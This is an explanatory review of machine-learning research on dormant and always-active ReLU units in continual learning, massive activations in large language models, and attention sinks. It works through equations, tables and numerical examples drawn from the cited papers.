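A ReLU unit can also be active on too many inputs. If its weighted sum is positive on every input, the unit is linear. It still receives gradients, but it no longer helps the network represent anything a linear layer couldn't. Its dormancy score may be normal.

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, therefore track each unit's firing rate p, the fraction of inputs on which its sum is positive. They measure how much information the unit's on/off state carries with the entropy

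$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at a rate of 50%, about 0.29 bits at 5% or 95%, and about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. Adding this up over all units gives an upper limit on the information in the network's whole on/off pattern. The true amount is lower when units duplicate one another.

The load-balancing method adds an offset to each unit's sum before the ReLU. After each batch, the offset goes up by 0.001 if the unit's average firing rate is below a target range and down by 0.001 if it is above. Because the offset doesn't depend on gradients, it can revive a unit that receives no gradient.

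One of their tests, continual ImageNet, is a sequence of 2,000 tasks. In each task, a small network learns to tell apart two randomly chosen kinds of photograph. Later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy indicates lost plasticity. With ordinary training, most firing rates fell towards zero, and accuracy over the last 100 tasks was 79.0%. ReDo removed most of the silent units, but many of the remaining units then fired on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy reached only 81.7%. Continual backpropagation reached 88.8% from the same starting configuration.

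Standard techniques did about as well as the best resetting method. Weight decay alone reached 88.6% accuracy, and combining it with BatchNorm, which normalises each unit's sum over a batch, reached 88.8%. Adding ReDo to that combination made no measurable difference. Load balancing with a target of 50% raised accuracy to 89.8%. This one-point gain is small, but it appeared on all ten task sequences.

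The other test starts with five classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and adds five more at each stage. A network retrained from scratch at every stage averaged 76.6% accuracy over the last stages. The table shows results for networks that trained continually, with units counted as dormant at a threshold of 0.01.

| Method | Dormant units at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
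| ReDo | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary training | 50.0% | 74.4% |
| Shrinking the weights and adding noise | 19.5% | 75.5% |
| Pulling weights towards their initial values | at most 5% | 76.9% |
| Load balancing at 50% | at most 5% | 78.0% |

Here ReDo ended with more dormant units and lower accuracy than ordinary training. The dormancy score identifies the three weakest methods in the table but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

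Robine and colleagues measured other proposed signs of lost plasticity in the same runs. Dohare and colleagues reported that weights grow as plasticity declines. In the CIFAR-100 test, however, the networks with the most dormant units had the smallest weights, because weight decay shrinks the weights of units that receive no gradient. On continual ImageNet, weight size mostly reflected whether a network used BatchNorm. Effective rank, roughly the number of directions a layer uses, was 92 after ordinary training on continual ImageNet and between 257 and 333 for the networks with BatchNorm and weight decay. On CIFAR-100, it did not order the methods consistently.

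Robine and colleagues conclude that firing rates are informative on both tests and that the other measures are not. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they judge firing rates from a full histogram but each of the other measures from a single number. A firing rate of 50% is also not always best. Their most accurate network on continual ImageNet, at 91.2%, used weight decay and a LayerNorm without learned gains or shifts. Its firing rates were spread across the whole range from 0 to 100%, and forcing them all to 50% lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

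### Cause or symptom?

The best evidence that inactive units help cause the problem is that ReDo restored DQN's performance at high replay ratios, while resetting other units hurt it. But ReDo also helped when Sokar and colleagues used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so units always receive some gradient. There were only slightly fewer dormant units than with ReLU, and performance still dropped without resets, so the zero gradient of a dead ReLU unit can't be the whole explanation.

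Networks can also lose plasticity when few of their units are silent. The clearest example is ReDo on continual ImageNet, where few units were silent but accuracy was about seven points below that of continual backpropagation. Conversely, a network can perform well with many units that rarely fire. In the Atari game DemonAttack, Robine and colleagues found that almost all units of an ordinary Rainbow agent, a successor to DQN, had very low firing rates. The agent still scored 50.6 on a scale where a human scores 1, compared with 55.9 for an agent with LayerNorm and load balancing.

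Better performance after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention restored plasticity. Park and colleagues show this with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained one network on a tenth of CIFAR-100 and then on the full dataset, and it reached a lower test accuracy than a network trained on the full dataset from the start. Dropout raised the first network's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points and the second's by 10.1. The gap between them hardly changed, so dropout had mainly made both networks generalise better. Load balancing could have a similar general benefit. The natural check would be to use it on a network trained from scratch at each stage, but Robine and colleagues don't report that experiment.

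The experiment with a tenth of the data is also an example of plasticity loss without a change in the labels or the kind of data. Park and colleagues left ReDo out of their generalisation tests because earlier work had found that it doesn't help there. In their trainability tests, where they repeatedly shuffled the labels or pixels of handwritten digits, ReDo and continual backpropagation preserved training accuracy under most conditions. Resetting inactive units therefore seems more reliable for helping a network fit new data than for helping it generalise.

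Lyle and colleagues, as summarised by Park and colleagues, argue that changing data or targets trigger the problem, and that dead units, always-active units and large weights follow from it and make further training harder. This is consistent with Sokar and colleagues' finding that the number of dormant units jumped each time they shuffled the labels. If so, inactive units are a symptom that also contributes to the problem, which would explain why removing them alone sometimes isn't enough.

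Linear networks don't lose plasticity, according to several papers that Park and colleagues cite. Their method, AID, pushes a network towards linear behaviour. During training, each unit passes on only positive sums with probability p and only negative sums with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a unit whose sum is always negative still passes it on, and can receive a gradient, about one time in ten. AID maintained high training accuracy in all the digit tests.

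This is compatible with the finding that always-active units are harmful. A ReLU network whose units have all become linear can no longer fit the nonlinear functions it could fit before, whereas a linear network could never fit them. AID does not make the network fully linear. After training, it multiplies positive sums by p and negative sums by 1 − p, so each unit still responds differently on either side of zero.

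## What are massive activations, and where do they come from?

In the dormancy score example, a single unit at 1,000 made 99 ordinary units look dormant. The hidden states of many large language models contain values that stand out even more. Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values massive activations and loosely define them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in their layer's hidden states. In the LLaMA2-7B matrix described earlier, whose median magnitude is 0.2, four values meet both thresholds, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The fifth-largest magnitude, 157, is above 100 but less than 1,000 times the median. The four massive activations are all in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. If a text has no full stop or line break, only the two at the first token appear.

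The tokens with massive activations differ between models. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token. LLaMA2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B also have them at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations occur in different channels from the outlier dimensions that Sun, Chen and colleagues found in the same models. Following Dettmers and colleagues, they count a channel as an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 250 tokens, whereas LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at two. A channel could meet both definitions if it were extreme at two tokens and moderately large at many others, but none did.

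Fixed thresholds fail on small models. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter language model. A few channels at one token grew much larger than the rest, as they do in large models, but the largest was only about 400 times the median. The paper's figures imply a magnitude of about 45 when it began to decline. By the 2024 thresholds, this model has no massive activations. McClendon and colleagues therefore use the term for the largest channel at the most extreme token, in the layer where its ratio to the median is highest, whatever its size.

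Every network has a largest channel, so they also measure how far the leading channels stand apart from the rest. They sort the token's channels by magnitude and take the largest ratio between neighbours in the list. For magnitudes of 900, 850, 40 and 38, the largest ratio is 850/40, or about 21, which separates the first two channels from the others. In Pythia-410m, a public model with 410 million parameters, the ratio rose from about 1 to about 17 during training. It stayed low in the 51-million-parameter model, so no large gap separated that model's leading channels from the rest.

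The ratio to the median can also be misleading. In one layer of the small model, the ratio kept rising after the largest value had begun to fall, because the median fell faster.

### Setting the values to zero or to their means

Setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero makes the model fail, but setting them to their average values does not, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same in LLaMA2-13B. They changed the activations only in the layer where these first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model) and let the later layers run as usual. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five sets of test questions.

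| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

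Three of the five test sets have two answer choices per question and the other two mostly have four, so guessing would average about 40% accuracy. The models did no better than that after zeroing.

A massive activation can be written as μ + δ, where μ is its average over many texts and δ depends on the particular text. Setting the activation to its mean removes only δ, while setting it to zero removes both. Removing δ barely affects performance, so nearly all the damage from zeroing must come from losing μ. The network can't work without μ, even though μ is the same for every text and so carries no information about any of them. However, δ could still matter on a rare kind of text, because average scores could hide the effect.

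Zeroing massive activations also amplifies the token's other values, because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the whole hidden state. Suppose a token in a model with 4,096 channels has massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, and its other channels have a root mean square of 0.5. The root mean square of the whole hidden state is then about 46, so the next block receives an ordinary value of 0.2 as 0.004. After the two massive activations are zeroed, the block receives the same 0.2 as 0.4, about 90 times as much. This amplification may cause some of the damage from zeroing.

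The result for the mean holds very widely, unlike the result for zero. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models, with a special start-of-text token before each input. These are some of the resulting WikiText perplexities.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
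| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1%. Massive activations therefore seem to be constant nearly everywhere but necessary only in some models. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models need them, though zeroing showed a weak tendency to do the most harm in models where the values rise abruptly in early layers, stay flat and fall abruptly at the end.

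This tendency may arise because the test zeroes the values only where they first appear. If a single block writes the whole value, this removes it permanently. Falcon-2-11B builds its largest values in several steps, so later blocks may restore much of what the test removed. A small loss in such a model is therefore weaker evidence that the values are unnecessary.

### How a network writes, carries and erases a spike

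Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations, which they also call spikes, through the blocks of several Llama and Qwen models. They count each layer's attention block and feed-forward block separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, and block 4 is the feed-forward block of the second layer. Before block 4, the tokens that will carry spikes have hidden states of ordinary size. Block 4 outputs extreme values in the spike channels, and the residual connection adds them to the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues first saw the values in the same layer of this model.

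The next 57 blocks barely change the spike, because the values they add in the spike channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign, and the hidden state returns to its normal range.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the blocks that create the spikes step-up blocks and the blocks that cancel them step-down blocks. Other models follow the same pattern with small differences. Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, and in Qwen2.5 14B four blocks near the end cancel the spikes.

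### The quadratic amplifier

A feed-forward block can produce such a large output in one step because a SwiGLU unit multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. For a normalised hidden state x, a unit with gate weights a and "up" weights b outputs SiLU(a·x)(b·x). SiLU barely changes large positive inputs (SiLU(5) is 4.97), so when a·x is large and positive, the output is close to (a·x)(b·x). If b points in nearly the same direction as a, so that b ≈ ca, the output is roughly c(a·x)², and doubling a·x roughly quadruples it. In the step-up block of Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found units with nearly parallel gate and "up" weights, and unusually large weights from those units to the spike channels.

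To get the block's output in channel k, add up the units, each multiplied by its output weight D to that channel:

$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(a_i\cdot x)(b_i\cdot x) = x^\top U_k\,x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,a_i b_i^\top$$

Only the symmetric part of the matrix, S = (U + Uᵀ)/2, affects the result, because xᵀUx and xᵀUᵀx are the same number. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. In terms of these,

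$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2$$

For most channels, no eigenvalue stands out. For spike channels, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one eigenvalue λ that is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so a single term, λ(v·x)², accounts for nearly all of the output. The last step uses the length of x. RMSNorm gives every hidden state a root mean square of 1 (treating the learned gains as part of the weights that follow), so the squares of its d channels sum to d and its length is √d. If θ is the angle between x and v, then v·x = √d cos θ, and

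$$y_k \approx \lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$$

The paper's last line has √d cos θ instead of d cos²θ, but √d cos θ does not follow from the line before it and is presumably a misprint.

Squaring the cosine makes the amplifier very selective. In a model with 4,096 channels, a randomly chosen direction has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so a typical hidden state would produce an output of about λ, while a perfectly aligned one would produce 4,096λ. If the output were proportional to the cosine itself, the aligned output would be only about 64 times larger. The approximation gives x and −x the same output, which is inaccurate for a real SwiGLU unit with parallel weights. In such a unit, reversing x makes the gate's input strongly negative, so SiLU returns almost zero and no spike appears.

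Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that a model's spike channels share almost the same direction v, so a token aligned with v activates all of them together. The ratio between the values of two spike channels is then λ₁/λ₂ for any token, because d cos²θ cancels. The magnitudes in the LLaMA2-7B example fit this well. If the two largest belong to one token and the next two to the other, the ratios are 2,622/1,547 = 1.69 and 802/477 = 1.68.

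SwiGLU makes abrupt spikes easy to produce, but it isn't required. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found spikes in models they trained with other kinds of block.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give RMSNorm a larger role in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation appears in layer 7. In earlier layers, the RMSNorm before each feed-forward block produces outputs of similar size for the first token and the others. At layer 7, the first token's output is much larger because its hidden state is concentrated in the channels where RMSNorm's gains are largest. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activation and that RMSNorm regulates its size.

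The two accounts are largely compatible. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the gains into the feed-forward weights, so their eigenvalue and direction v include an effect that Shi and colleagues attribute to RMSNorm. The claim that everything happens in one layer is less general, because Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks.

### Why first tokens and delimiters set it off

Almost any token will develop a spike if it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in the first position, and 31,887 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens produced a spike. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested, but the same tokens rarely produced spikes later in a text. Most of the tokens that produced no spike in the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had probably changed little during training.

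Because the first token can attend only to itself, each head returns that token's own value vector, and the attention block reduces to one fixed linear map. At later positions, the block's output also depends on the preceding tokens. The early attention blocks can therefore learn to turn first tokens towards the direction v without allowing for different contexts. This explains how the network can single out the first position so reliably, but not why it learns to do so during training.

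The representations of full stops and line breaks also turn towards v, but in more steps. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the vector of RMSNorm's learned gains, so they are unusually large after early normalisation. This makes the delimiter attend mainly to itself in many heads. It is then in almost the same situation as a first token, and the same linear map turns its representation towards v.

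This account doesn't explain why, in LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, even though later ones start from the same embedding. Perhaps the later ones attend to the first instead of to themselves.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest reasons why these tokens are useful places to store a constant. Every later token can attend to the first one, so a value stored there is always available. Delimiters and words such as "of" carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. The delay of a few layers may give the network time to move any meaning these tokens have to other positions.

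Massive activations don't require a special start-of-text token in every model. Qwen3-4B has no such token, and Shi and colleagues found that its first token still ends up with almost the same hidden state whatever the input. But Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input began with a start-of-text token. They also found exceptions to the rule about weak words in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, where words such as "polished" and "cold" can carry massive activations.

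### How a large value reduces gradients

Because of normalisation, making a token's hidden state larger barely changes what the next block computes, but it does change training. If a hidden state is ten times as large, changing one of its channels by a fixed small amount has only a tenth of the effect on the normalised copy. For a hidden state x, its normalised copy y and the learned gains g, the sizes of the gradients satisfy

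$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right\rVert \le \frac{\max_j |g_j|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right\rVert$$

This covers the gradient that comes back through the block. The gradient that passes straight along the residual stream does not shrink.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026, summarised by McClendon and colleagues) use this bound to explain massive activations. A token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them, and a large hidden state keeps the total down. To test this, they changed the attention block so that less gradient flowed back through the value vectors. The massive activations shrank, although the later tokens still attended heavily to the same token. This is good evidence that gradients are part of the cause.

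McClendon and colleagues checked the bound in their 51-million-parameter model by removing one large channel at a time. The gradient's size multiplied by the token's root mean square (RMS) was always between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest channel changed the RMS by only about 5%. The reduction in gradients therefore depends on the overall size of the hidden state, to which several channels contribute. Since the factor 1/RMS follows from the normalisation formula, this check does little to explain why the values grow.

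### Weight decay and the size of the peak

The gradient bound gives a reason for a hidden state to be at least a certain size. It doesn't explain why growth stops. McClendon and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, and their argument starts from the weights w through which earlier blocks write to a given channel. The optimiser AdamW changes them at each step by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)$$

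where η is the learning rate, u is the gradient after Adam has rescaled it, and λ is now the weight-decay coefficient. Define the growth rate G = −(w·u)/‖w‖², which measures how strongly the gradient pushes w to become longer. Ignoring terms in η², the squared length of w changes by 2η‖w‖²(G − λ) per step. The weights grow while G is above λ and stop growing when the two are equal.

Suppose the channel's magnitude m is proportional to ‖w‖, and the push G‖w‖ varies as some power m^q. Then G varies as m^(q−1), and setting G = λ gives

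$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

When McClendon and colleagues trained the model with different values of the weight decay λ, the peak varied roughly as λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the weight decay about halved it. The measured exponents ranged from −0.51 to −0.57. Stronger decay also made the peak come earlier, and without decay, no peak appeared before training ended.

An exponent of −1/2 requires q = −1. They chose q to fit the data, so the agreement alone does not test the model. But q = −1 also implies that, before decay matters, each step should increase ‖w‖ by an amount proportional to 1/‖w‖. Its square should then grow linearly, and ‖w‖ should grow as the square root of time. They observed this growth before the peak.

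The model doesn't explain why the massive activation declines after its peak. With a weight decay of 0.1, the activation shrank even though the length of w continued to rise, from 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

They also continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. The median magnitude of the hidden state kept rising when they removed weight decay and fell by 11% when they kept it, even with a constant learning rate. This is direct evidence that weight decay controls the general scale of activations, but less direct evidence that it controls the massive activation, which levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling.

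Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same effect of removing weight decay in much larger models. They trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time.

| Change from the standard run | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.1, 100 billion tokens) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 | 11.8 |
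| Four times the learning rate | 2,723 | 10.2 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |

The best model in the table has one of the smallest maxima, and the model with the largest maximum is slightly worse than the standard one. The size of the maximum is therefore a poor guide to how well training has gone. Despite the lower value after 200 billion tokens, massive activations do not always shrink late in training. In Ling-mini, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training, the largest value rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

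### Why single channels grow

The basic arithmetic of a transformer does not favour individual channels. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the network's function unchanged but spread a large value in one channel over many. So it is odd that training puts massive activations in one or two channels.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, attribute this alignment with single channels to Adam. According to McClendon and colleagues' summary, Elhage and colleagues first ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes. Adam divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so its step depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two channels is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves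 along that line in any coordinate system. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own magnitude and moves along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates rather than (1, 1).

The division also amplifies small but steady gradients. A weight whose gradient is always 0.000001 gets steps as large as one whose gradient is always 1. McClendon and colleagues measured the effect in Pythia, which used a weight decay of 0.01. Without Adam's rescaling, the large channels had growth rates of about 0.0001, far too low to offset the decay. With the rescaling, their growth rates were above 0.01, while randomly chosen channels still had rates near zero.

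Adam's rescaling helps sustain large channels, but it doesn't determine which ones stay large, because the growth rates of channels that later collapsed overlapped with those of channels that stayed large. Different random seeds also produce massive activations in different channels.

Some evidence suggests that the optimiser contributes to outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, replacing Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular channels. The model did not develop the usual outliers.

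### Massive activations in recent models

Massive activations are still common, but they vary enormously in size. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 checkpoints from eight model families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens in all. The table compares models of roughly similar size. The median is taken over the single token where the largest value occurs, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues took it over a whole layer.

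| Model | Largest magnitude | Median at that token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 122.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22,144 | 8.62 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 |

Values this large cause practical problems. The common 16-bit format float16 cannot represent values above about 65,500, and Owen and colleagues note that Gemma 3 models produced infinite values in it. Storing the hidden states of Qwen3-32B as 8-bit integers with a single scale would require steps of about 278, so a typical value of 12 would round to zero.

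Chen, Tian and colleagues count 20 of the 24 checkpoints as meeting the 2024 definition. But by their own figures, two of the 20 fall short of the required ratio. Qwen3.5-27B has a ratio of about 742, and Gemma-2-2B has a ratio of about 59. A model can also have very large values and still fail the definition. Qwen2.5-1.5B reaches 7,968, but the median at the same token is 13.9, so the ratio is about 570.

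Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of the maximum activation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which routes each token through a few of many small feed-forward blocks, has a maximum 23 times lower than the ordinary Qwen3-32B. These comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways besides the one of interest, and Chen, Tian and colleagues don't claim to have found the causes.

### Hybrid models

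Some recent models have spikes with a different shape because they use two kinds of attention. In the full attention described earlier, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. Hybrid models use linear attention in most layers and full attention in a few. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that spikes in these models peak immediately before each full-attention layer.

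Su and colleagues identified the token that receives the most attention in each text and followed its largest value from layer to layer. In ten models with one full-attention layer in every 12, this value peaked directly before the full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. They also trained small models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late. The peak always formed just before that layer, so its location depends on where the full-attention layer is and not on a fixed depth.

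In a model that Su and colleagues traced in detail, layer 11 writes the spike and layer 12, which uses full attention, cancels most of it with an opposite update. The same sequence occurs in Llama 2 7B, but there it spans nearly the whole network instead of about one layer. The values fall less between spikes when full-attention layers are closer together. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Gated DeltaNet, the values between two spikes stayed at 18% of the smaller spike with one full-attention layer in 12, 27% with one in six and 78% with one in three. With full attention in every layer, the spikes merge into the long plateau of an ordinary transformer.

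The hybrid models also depend on these values. In six Gated DeltaNet models, Su and colleagues zeroed the first token's four largest values before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, whereas zeroing four random values had almost no effect. Accuracy fell only slightly on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning (70.1% to 66.8%), but it fell from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest test of finding a detail in a long text. This would be expected if the large values matter mainly for full attention, which such models need for recalling details.

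Zeroing the spikes also shrinks RMSNorm's divisor, which amplifies the other channels. When Su and colleagues kept the divisor at its original value, substantial losses remained, so this amplification can't be the whole explanation in these models. Retrieval accuracy also fell when they replaced the spikes with the channel's mean. This doesn't conflict with the LLaMA2 result, because the channel's mean removes the spike, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues preserved it by using the mean of the massive activation itself.

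A hybrid design may also explain the small maxima in Qwen3.5, where every fourth layer uses full attention. Those layers have an output gate, a learned factor that can scale down what attention adds to the residual stream. Su and colleagues found that adding such gates to the full-attention layers of their own models greatly reduced the spikes, though a small peak remained before each of those layers.

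## Why do attention heads settle on an uninformative token?

In hybrid models, the largest activations peak just before the full-attention layers, which suggests that attention uses them. In ordinary transformers, the tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks. A head may place 90% of its weight on the first word of a text, even if that word is just "The". Researchers have proposed several explanations of what a model gains from this apparent waste.

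### Sink scores and sink rates

Gu and colleagues measure sinks in two steps. For one head and a text of T tokens, the sink score of token k is the average weight it receives from the tokens that can attend to it. The sink rate is the share of the model's N heads in which this score exceeds a threshold ε, usually 0.3:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{T} a_{tk}, \qquad \text{sink rate}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{heads}} \mathbf{1}[\alpha_k > \varepsilon]$$

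In the earlier example, "The" received weights of 1.00, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. Its score is 0.925, well above the threshold. Compare a head that spreads its weight evenly:

| Attending token | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| down | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Sink score** | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

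This head has two sinks by the 0.3 threshold, although it weights all available tokens equally. Early tokens score higher only because the first rows divide the weight among fewer tokens. In a text of 64 tokens, the first token would score 0.07 with the same kind of head, so the threshold makes sense only for longer texts. Gu and colleagues keep the length fixed, for example at 64 tokens, when they compare models.

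Gu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 because it is fairly strict and not very sensitive to text length, but they say there is no principled way to find the best value. The threshold makes a large difference to the sink rate. They report a rate of 99% for LLaMA3-8B at 0.3, whereas *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports 46% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B at 0.8.

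Sinks don't depend on meaningful text. When Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B random tokens, the sink rate was still 91%, but it fell to zero when they repeated a single token. In models that encode position only through the distance between tokens, as Llama does, all copies of the repeated token have the same hidden state, so each copy has massive activations and attention spreads over all of them.

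### How a head can do nothing

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head can't give every token zero weight when none is relevant. It can still output almost nothing if most of the weight falls on a token with a very small value vector.

Suppose "down" gives weights of 0.88, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04 to the four tokens, and their value vectors are (0.02, −0.01), (1, 0.5), (−0.4, 1.2) and (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is about (0.05, 0.03), with a length of 0.06. Without "The", the other three weights would grow to 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. The output would be about (0.28, 0.36), with a length of 0.46, more than seven times as long. The residual connection adds the output to the hidden state of "down", so that state hardly changes when the sink is present.

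Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start-of-text token has the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. Researchers noticed this in older models too, and called it "null attention" or a "no-op", meaning an operation that does nothing. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), other work calls tokens with high attention and unusually small values "value-state drains".

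### From spike to sink

A head must be able to locate the sink token reliably in any text. Massive activations make this possible because of how normalisation transforms them. Suppose again that, of the four massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B matrix, the two largest belong to the first token and the other two to a full stop. Suppose also that the remaining channels have a root mean square of 0.5. Ignoring signs and learned gains, RMSNorm gives the following:

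| Token | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,622 and 1,547; others about 0.5 | 55.1 and 32.5; others about 0.01 |
| Full stop | 802 and 477; others about 0.5 | 55.0 and 32.7; others about 0.03 |

The first token's spikes are more than three times as large as the full stop's, but their normalised vectors are nearly identical. Both vectors are sparse, with two large entries and the rest close to zero.

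A head computes a token's key by multiplying this vector by the key matrix. Only the two large entries matter much, so the key is approximately

$$k \approx 55\,w_1 + 33\,w_2$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the rows of the key matrix for the two spike channels. These rows are fixed after training, so every spike token has almost the same key in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions, out of 128 in a Llama 2 7B head. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In heads without one, the queries have no such preference.

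This also explains how a token with an enormous hidden state can have a short key. RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, so the key's length depends on the rows w₁ and w₂, which can be small. The value vector can be short for the same reason. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the sink's high score comes from the angle between query and key, not from their lengths. Suppose a query has length 20, the sink key has length 6 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and 63 ordinary keys have length 15 and cosines of 0.1. In a head with 128 dimensions, the scores are 20 × 6 × 0.8/√128 ≈ 8.5 for the sink and 20 × 15 × 0.1/√128 ≈ 2.7 for each other key. After softmax, the sink receives 84% of the weight, although its key is less than half as long as the others.

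The timing fits this account. Shi and colleagues found that sinks begin in the layer immediately after the one that creates the massive activations.

### Which token becomes the sink

Sinks usually form at the first token, but training can move them. Gu and colleagues trained small models (about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings) on 5 billion tokens. In the standard run, 18% of heads had a sink at the first token. When a random token replaced the first token of every training sequence, the rate rose to 27%. When random tokens replaced the first two, the sink mostly moved to the second token (14% of heads, against 2% for the first). The sink also moved to a fixed token placed in the second or third position. Heads therefore seem to settle on a token because it is predictable or carries no information, rather than because it comes first.

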